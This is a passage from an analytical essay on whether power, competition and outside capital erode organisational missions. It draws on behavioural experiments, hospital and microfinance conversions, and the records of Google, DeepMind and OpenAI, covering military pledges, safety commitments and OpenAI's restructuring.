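The leaders in Bendahan's second experiment were about 21 years old, got their power by chance and lost it when the session ended. A founder wanted her power, has held it for years and uses it in front of employees, reporters and investors. She could also gain or lose thousands of times as much as they could.

Higher stakes could make a founder behave worse than the students in Switzerland. The students' selfish choices were most common when the reward tripled, and the evidence from India suggests that holding office has a similar effect on experienced politicians and officials who can make a lot of money from it. But a founder has more to lose if people find out. Brazilian mayors seem to have stolen less when voters or prosecutors could punish them, whereas the students faced no punishment. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the decisions a founder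 makes out of sight, such as how to describe an ambiguous test result, than to whether she keeps her public promises.

The experiments also cover much less time. Critics of laboratories worry about slow changes that take years, such as making each round of safety tests a little shorter than the last. The closest of these experiments is Bendahan's, which ran 15 rounds in a single session.

Most of these studies also measured a simple form of selfishness, taking money from other people. Creighton and Yudkowsky worried more about people who do wrong for a cause. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2015 study by David Dubois, Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky, which found that power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit and less willing to lie for somebody else's. This finding may not apply to a founder who breaks a promise for the good of humanity by releasing a model early, because the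 release may also raise the value of her shares. The experiment did not test people who could tell themselves they were lying for both reasons.

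## Evidence on whether competition and outside capital erode a mission

A founder who releases a model early may worry about a rival's launch as well as the value of her shares. The race model and the theory of resource dependence both predict that outside pressure changes what organisations do, whoever runs them. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in experiments and in studies of hospitals, small lenders and technology companies that took on new owners.

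### Forty-five tests of one question

Earlier experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse had conflicting results, perhaps because each team used a different task. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many teams to design a test of the same question. They received 95 designs, chose 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the tests, about 400 to each, and roughly half the people in each test faced competition. The teams had to register their methods in advance, which made it harder to hide a disappointing result.

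In one test, people reported how many puzzles they had solved in five minutes and earned £0.10 for each. Those who were competing earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers could check who had exaggerated. In another test, people did a dull task on a screen, some of them competing for a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

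Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The pooled effect was −0.086 standard deviations (margin of error −0.144 to −0.027), less than half the size that researchers usually call small. If 50 out of 100 people met some moral standard without competition, about 47 would meet it with competition.

The results varied widely between tests. Seven found at least some evidence that competition made people behave worse, two found that it made them behave better, and the other 36 found no clear effect. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten test designs.

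Huber and colleagues looked for features of the tests that might explain the variation. One was whether behaving badly helped people win, as it did in 26 of the tests. A laboratory in a race faces the same situation, because skipping safety checks saves time. But this feature and two others together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation.

The teams also rated one another's designs, and the better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition. This is limited evidence against an effect, because half the tests give a less precise estimate and the ratings did not predict the results across all 45. The study as a whole is also limited because participants competed online against strangers for up to 15 minutes, and the average bonus was capped at £1.70.

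One of the 45 teams had participants play a number-guessing game against an opponent, then a separate game that tested their honesty. Isler (2023) reports in *Does competition make us less moral?* that the losers became less honest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. This could matter for laboratories that fall behind, although a trailing team in the race model cuts its precautions to catch up, and these losers had no lead to close. The team found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when Isler wrote.

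*Competition and cheating* reports five further experiments. Competition made people less aware that they faced a moral question, which helped explain why they cheated. The effect was weaker in people with a strong moral identity, the trait DeCelles measured in her study of power.

### The price of a mouse

In the best-known experiment in this field, *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. Of the people who chose alone, 45.9 per cent took €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a split, they received the money and a mouse died. Of the sellers, 72.2 per cent were willing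 to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that nearly the same share of mice died either way, 45.9 per cent when people chose alone and 47.7 per cent when they bargained. They also thought that choosing alone in Falk and Szech's experiment was more like buying in a market than bargaining was, because shoppers usually take or leave a fixed price. The two groups also differed in several ways at once. For example, people alone chose once, while pairs bargained ten times, with one round picked at random to count.

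Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation. These percentages were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One choice | Ten choices |
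|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The market made no clear difference once the number of choices was the same, but repetition made a large difference. This is partly because someone with ten chances to behave badly is more likely to do so at least once. But the typical choices of students who chose repeatedly were also worse. Judged by their median choice, about 57 per cent of those who chose ten times would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, whether or not they were in a market.

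The students' behaviour did not decline steadily over the ten rounds. About 40 per cent of those who decided alone never changed the price they would accept, while the others raised and lowered it. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have felt like permission for a selfish one in another. Similarly, a chief executive who has delayed one model for safety might feel entitled to hurry the next.

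### When somebody else would do it anyway

Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the mouse experiment did not identify any alternative to markets that would do less moral damage. In their reply, Falk and Szech suggested that markets might do this damage because traders learn from one another what is normal, share the guilt, and, in a large market, can tell themselves that someone else would trade if they did not.

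The third idea resembles the argument many founders of AI laboratories use. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, tested it with groups of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade only one unit per round, so a refusal could reduce the number of trades. In another, any trader could supply or buy everything, so one person's refusal had no effect.

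When each person could trade only one unit, 16 per cent tried to make trades that cancelled a donation and earned them almost nothing, compared with 83 per cent when anyone could replace them. Repetition cannot explain the difference, because everyone had the same number of rounds. Ziegler and colleagues also found some decline in ethical behaviour in the one-unit market, compared with people who made the same number of decisions alone, so they disagree with Bartling and colleagues about whether ordinary bargaining has an effect.

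Traders in every version considered the trades about equally inappropriate. Replaceable traders therefore still had much the same view of what was right, but had stopped acting on it. Groups of people with typical moral preferences did just as badly, so a few ruthless people were not responsible.

Each trader was right that refusing alone would not save any donations, but together the traders cancelled them. They also underestimated how much the other traders cared about the donations. Founders who are sure that their rivals would never slow down could be making a similar mistake. The experiment cannot show whether they are, because that depends on what those particular rivals would do.

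### Hospitals that became businesses

Researchers cannot randomly assign owners to charities the way they can assign students to markets. The closest substitute for such an experiment may be the several hundred American non-profit hospitals that have become for-profit companies.

Joynt, Orav and Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). The converted hospitals raised their profit margins by 2.2 percentage points, against 0.4 points for the others. Relative to the other hospitals, they showed no significant change in death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, or in the proportion of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Harvard Gazette's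 *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reported Jha's conclusion that anyone who wanted better hospital care should regard legal status as "a distraction".

Hospitals often convert because they are close to failing, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. New money might improve a hospital while its new owners cut the charitable work, and each effect could hide the other. To isolate the effect of conversion, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used changes in some states' laws that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. They argue that these laws affected hospitals only by changing their chance of converting. Their data cover 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted.

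They found that conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients and employ fewer social workers. The hospitals did more of the profitable kinds of surgery, and patients were less satisfied. Business graduates replaced doctors on their boards, much as Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Joynt and her colleagues mainly measured how well hospitals treated the patients they had, while Herpfer and colleagues paid more attention to which patients and services the hospitals favoured. A hospital could keep its death rate steady while doing less for the poor people it was founded to serve. The results do differ on Medicaid patients, but the earlier study's margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of two percentage points. *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, an older review by the economist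 Frank Sloan, also found no effect on admissions of Medicaid or uninsured patients, though it did find an increase in pneumonia complications.

Herpfer and colleagues note that the hospitals' tax exemption had required them to provide the services they cut after converting. This supports the view that commitments last when outsiders enforce them. The managers may have cared no more about poor patients before the conversion than after it.

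Researchers looking for mission drift must also decide whose figures to trust. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* followed 429 agencies that changed owners between 2016 and 2019, most of which had not been non-profit. Within three years their quality ratings rose by almost half a star and several self-reported scores improved, but their patients were hospitalised as often as before. AI laboratories write many of the safety reports on their own models, so outsiders have the same reason to look for independent measures.

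### Lenders to the poor

Microfinance organisations make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later took money from investors. Critics feared these organisations would move on to richer customers, because one large loan costs less to manage than ten small ones.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested whether microfinance lenders had drifted away from poorer customers, using 11 years of data on 379 lenders in 74 countries. Their main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less. They found no increase in it across the industry, and no general move towards city customers or away from group loans. However, lenders that earned more profit per customer tended to make larger loans, unless they had also become more efficient. The data came from lenders that rating agencies had assessed, so the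 findings may not apply to the many small charities that never sought a rating.

In *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), Bert D'Espallier and colleagues followed 66 lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies. After the change, the lenders charged lower interest but made larger loans. The larger loans may mean that they had stopped serving the poorest people. But Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz had pointed out in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011) that loan sizes can also grow because successful borrowers return for larger loans, or because a lender uses profits from richer customers to subsidise poorer customers.

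The most notorious case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity in 1990. In 2007 its owners sold about 30 per cent of its shares to the public for more than $400 million. It was charging its customers, mostly poor women, more than 80 per cent interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, said that such lending was meant to fight moneylenders, and that Compartamos had become one. But it had charged very high rates well before the sale, so the sale cannot have caused them. Charities and development bodies had owned about two thirds of the company, and could spend their gains on similar work elsewhere.

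### Companies that sold shares to the public

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein studied nearly 2,000 American technology companies that applied to list their shares between 1985 and 2003. Some withdrew their applications, often because the stock market fell in the following weeks. A market-wide fall reveals little about one company's research, so Bernstein could use these falls to separate the effect of listing from the differences between companies that list and those that do not.

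Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but other inventors cited their new patents roughly 40 per cent less. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, perhaps because they had less to fear from investors. If that is the reason, the founders' votes at Anthropic might protect its long-term research, including its safety research.

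Patent citations measure influence, and a company can do influential research without any ethical purpose. Bernstein's results are more useful as evidence about turnover, since they suggest that going public can change who works at a company within a few years. Newly rich employees at a laboratory can also afford to leave.

Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) that listed companies produced more and better patents than private ones in industries that rely heavily on outside money, but had no clear advantage in other industries. Frontier labs need outside money more than almost any other business, so going public could help their research even if it also makes investors harder to ignore.

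### Ethics work at four AI companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics reviews and principles, but they lose influence over its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, because a company could suppress ethics even if everyone there sincerely believed in its principles.

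Frimpong used company policies, public statements, press reports and academic work to examine whether ethics staff at four companies could delay or change a product. All four had visible ethics structures and none had openly rejected ethics, but Frimpong concluded that the structures had less authority than their prominence suggested. Faster competition left less time for reviews, and staff who objected often had no way to stop a launch.

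This description is plausible, but the method cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and already had documented disputes about ethics or governance. The study would have needed, for comparison, some companies that faced little competition, or some that faced strong competition but whose ethics teams had kept their authority.

Frimpong also worked alone and used only public documents, and acknowledges both limits. Public documents probably overrepresent conflict, because a researcher's resignation in protest is more likely to make the news than a review that quietly improves a product. Microsoft showed less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, but Frimpong still treated it as evidence that well-developed ethics structures come under strain. That may be true, but these cases cannot test the theory if it fits both open conflict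 and its absence.

A stronger study could measure how many days each company spent on safety reviews before and after a rival's major launch. It could also count how often reviewers asked for a delay and how often they got one. Most of these records are available only to the companies.

### How small effects could add up

The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found would hardly matter if a laboratory made only one important decision, but it could add up over many. Suppose an executive with no competitors would make a reckless choice 1 per cent of the time, and competition of the strength in those experiments would raise this to about 1.25 per cent. Over 100 independent decisions, her chance of making at least one reckless choice would rise from about 63 per cent to about 72 per cent.

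Small cuts in testing add up faster when rivals copy one another. Suppose two laboratories test their models for 12 weeks, and pressure leads each to shorten its tests by 2 per cent at every release. After 30 releases each, both would test for about six and a half weeks. If they took turns to release models, and each copied the other's latest testing period before making its own cut, both would be down to about three and a half weeks. Copying could also raise standards, as Amodei hopes, if a laboratory adopted its rival's stricter rules.

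None of these studies measured how such effects accumulate in an AI race. Huber and colleagues let each person take part only once, so they could not observe whether people get used to competition or behave worse over time. The students in Bartling's study made ten choices and did not steadily behave worse, which is slight evidence against gradual erosion. But they met a new partner in every round and had no rival whose standards they could gradually copy.

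The hospital research followed real organisations for years. It found that when a hospital converted and treated fewer emergency patients, non-profit hospitals nearby treated more of them and bore the cost, rather than copying the change. A careful AI laboratory could not easily make up for safety tests that a rival skipped, because it would not normally have access to the rival's model before release.

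## The record of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Economists have studied hospitals that turned from charities into businesses, but too few AI laboratories have made that change to be studied in the same way. However, lawsuits and departing employees have made public many of the contracts, emails and private notes behind the best-known changes of course. These documents make it possible to compare what the leaders of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI promised with what they were saying in private.

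### Google's warning about advertising

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described Google when it was still a research project at Stanford University. In an appendix, Brin and Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They concluded that there needed to be a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

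This was a warning, not a promise, and Google's founders soon built a search engine funded by advertising. They incorporated the company in September 1998, raised $25 million from investors the next year and began selling ads in 2000. When Google listed its shares in 2004, advertising brought in well over 90 per cent of its revenue, so the founders would have had almost no business if they had stayed academic. They told their new shareholders that relevant ads were useful to people and that Google did not accept payment for its search results. On the second point they kept to what they had written in 1998, when they called selling places in the results much more insidious than advertising.

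The need for money best explains this turn. There is no sign that the founders were planning an advertising company when they wrote the appendix, and they had few other ways to pay for a free service that needed thousands of computers. Emails that the US Justice Department used at Google's antitrust trial show the pressure the founders had predicted. In 2019, when advertising executives wanted more searches to meet a revenue target, the head of search, Ben Gomes, complained that his team was getting "too close to the money". The following year Google put Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been running advertising, in charge of search as well. The emails are evidence of pressure on the people who ran search, but they do not prove that the results were biased, and Google says that its advertising systems do not affect the ordinary results.

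### The promise not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Executives knew this might cause trouble. In emails that the New York Times later published, a senior scientist at Google's cloud business urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the contract.

About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with the armed forces on other projects. CBS News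 noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Pichai did not explain how the principles would be enforced.

At first the promise cost Google little, because the Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, though managers had hoped for much more. The cost rose in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have withdrawn even without the principles. Palantir took over Maven, which has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web.

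Google removed the weapons and surveillance bans in February 2025. It explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. In place of the bans, the company promised to respect international law and to check that the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh" its risks. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "Our values and our intent has not changed", but that many organisations now had capable models and Western democratic values were now under threat. He hoped that Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks, and he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

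Both developments were real, so an honest change of mind is possible. But Hassabis's reasons support a smaller change than the one Google made. Google could have added an exception for cyber defence and kept the ban on weapons. The wide availability of models is mainly a reason to think that refusing would achieve nothing. The traders in Ziegler's experiment could tell themselves the same thing when they cancelled donations for vaccines, because they were replaceable.

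### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the government. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

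A lawyer might have argued that even the 2018 promise allowed this contract, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The contract is much harder to reconcile with the 2014 agreement under which Google bought DeepMind, which builds Gemini. Hassabis has said that the agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of any DeepMind technology.

Refusing had become harder by then. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it turned down similar terms, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted them. OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits before it signed its own deal. After protests from staff and customers and at least one senior resignation, Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some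 guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, though the company had published only a small part of the text.

Google's staff also had less power to object than in 2018. About 1,000 people signed a letter against the new contract, roughly half a per cent of the workforce, compared with about 5 per cent for the Maven petition. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier revolt. Some employees had not heard of the letter.

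The research scientist Alex Turner tried to stop the deal from inside the company. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never gave Turner an answer. He learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

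Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had personally pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that they should have explained how staying at Google was consistent with the pledge, said that they no longer held it, or left. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and infers from its weak terms that Dean made no such threat. This is a guess, since Google might have let Dean go. Turner makes a stronger point when he asks what Google's ethically minded executives had achieved with their influence if they could not secure one binding restriction in a case like this. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders cannot check.

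Google has turned down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to records that Bloomberg saw, the decision followed an internal ethics review. The company had already dropped its ban on weapons by then, so it seems to have kept some of the commitment after withdrawing the written promise.

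Outside pressure explains Google's record on weapons better than corruption does. The company made its promise when its staff were the people it most needed to avoid upsetting. It dropped the promise after competitors had accepted military work and those staff had lost much of their leverage. Most of the well-known departures came after that decision, so turnover cannot have caused it. Turner left in June and Dean in August. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, writing that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

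Dean's reasons are less clear than Liguori's. He left with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation, in which Google will invest. He said the company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner later added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) crediting Dean with honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

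### DeepMind's attempts to govern itself

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Besides the limit on military use, they got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never published the names of the board's members. The board seems to have met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

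The founders then spent years trying to get more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

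Google had little reason to accept the limits that DeepMind's founders wanted, and DeepMind had little leverage. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders could have left, but without their models, their computers and probably many of their colleagues. This is close to a pure case of resource dependence. The founders had sold control before they had a reliable way to enforce the terms. They tried for about seven years to put limits on their owner, which is good evidence that they meant what they said in 2014.

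Hassabis has given a more favourable account. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that would not depend on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders and take part in discussions when safety questions came up. He may have sincerely drawn this lesson from years of failed negotiations. But Google had also left him no other option, and he may have found reasons to like this one only because of that.

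Competition then made DeepMind more useful to Google and less separate from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group the following April. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby around that time, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the remark and also reports that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic, like DeepMind a careful rival, was about to release something similar. If so, the rumour helped to start the race that changed DeepMind.

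DeepMind did keep its promise to use AI on other problems. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company put more than 200 million predictions online, free for anyone to use. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. Giving the predictions away may have cost Google some revenue from drug companies, but far less than holding back Gemini would.

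In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said he wanted time for "the big picture" as AGI came closer. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity". According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), employees blamed a loss of confidence inside the company on delayed models, departures and the fight over defence contracts.

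### What OpenAI's founders said in private

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

A month later, in January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He argued that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing the science was good for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

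When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, but the email shows that he had already expected this change in 2016. OpenAI's public promise of openness was broader than its founders' private intentions from the start. The company partly returned to openness in 2025, when it released two models that anyone can download and run.

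OpenAI's founders kept their promise to do without a financial return until they worked out what their plans would cost. Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million in its early years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) attributes $38 million of this to Musk. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own a majority of the shares, and later suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

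In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the limit would go to the charity. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The need for capital best explains why OpenAI created a for-profit arm, because people who were bitterly opposed on other matters agreed on that need before any of them had made money from OpenAI. Personal motives may also have played a part. In private notes from 2017, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed its form three months later "it was a lie". OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, and that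 Brockman was weighing Musk's demands for control. Even so, Brockman was thinking about becoming very rich well before OpenAI's success could have corrupted him. Altman took no shares in the for-profit arm, so a wish for influence, or a sincere belief that OpenAI had to grow, explains his conduct better than a wish for money.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018 that addressed the danger of a race to build AGI. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

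Few companies have promised to give up as much as OpenAI, which would have to abandon its products and disappoint its investors, perhaps when it was only a few months behind. But its own leaders would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. They might never have to make that decision if the leading laboratories stay so close together that each can believe it will build AGI first. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly about the arrival of AGI. The company does not appear to have invoked the clause, though it has not clearly broken the promise. But if the hurried release of ChatGPT happened as Mallaby describes, OpenAI treated a careful rival's expected success as a reason to move faster, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the clause.

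OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, though for other reasons. While its board was looking for a new chief executive, it discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed this in a 2025 deposition. He said that he had been very unhappy about the idea, that other directors had been much more supportive, and that the proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles.

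### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The charity's board had full authority over the company, and the directors owned no shares in it. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave the public almost no details.

Sutskever testified in a deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from screenshots given to him by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He also testified that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

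More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. In their letter, they complained that the board had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI could be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever himself signed it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Many trusted him, and the board had not explained itself. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which was unlikely to go through if the company collapsed. Their signatures do not show which reason mattered most. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It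 also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

This crisis is therefore much better evidence about who could control OpenAI than about whether its leaders had given up on safety. The board could use its authority only with the cooperation of the staff and of Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

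The promise was worded as a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it became easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its supply every year, the team's 20 units would have been about 7 per cent of the total after one year and 2 per cent after two. Even so, former staff told Fortune in 2024 that the team never got close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

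Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he did not explain what had happened to the 20 per cent.

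Competition is the explanation that fits this case best. The computers the team wanted could also train and run products, for which demand had grown enormously since ChatGPT. Leike and others left after failing to get what the company had promised them, so the loss of safety staff cannot have caused the broken promise, though it may have made the next such decision easier. By the end of 2024, only three of the eleven people named as founders in 2015 were still at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Murati had left in September, and Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October.

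OpenAI had asked employees who left earlier to sign agreements never to criticise it, and could cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, declined to sign even though he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose them. The silence of other former employees before that date is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

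### The 2025 conversion and the word "safely"

By 2024 OpenAI's plans had grown far beyond what donors could pay for. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the charity received $4,433 in contributions that year, down from about $5 million the year before. It had one employee and gave away $7.6 million. Altman wrote to staff in May 2025 that serving all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

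In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would make its business independent of the charity. It abandoned that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. Under the final plan, the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The new structure removed the limits on investors' profits.

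Suppose, for example, that investors had put in $10 billion and could take out at most ten times that. If the company ended up worth $120 billion, the charity would get $20 billion under the old rules and about $31 billion with a 26 per cent share. At $2 trillion, it would get $1.9 trillion under the old rules and $520 billion under the new ones. The conversion therefore gives the charity more if OpenAI is moderately successful but far less if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the outcome the limits were meant for.

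The need for capital is again the main explanation, and documents support it. The Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The founders' promise that a charity would stay in control was kept, at least formally, because two public officials could have blocked the restructuring.

The change that attracted most attention was to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024) gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next year's form, which Altman signed in November 2025, replaced this with ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noted that the word "safely" was gone and linked the change to OpenAI's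 growing focus on profit.

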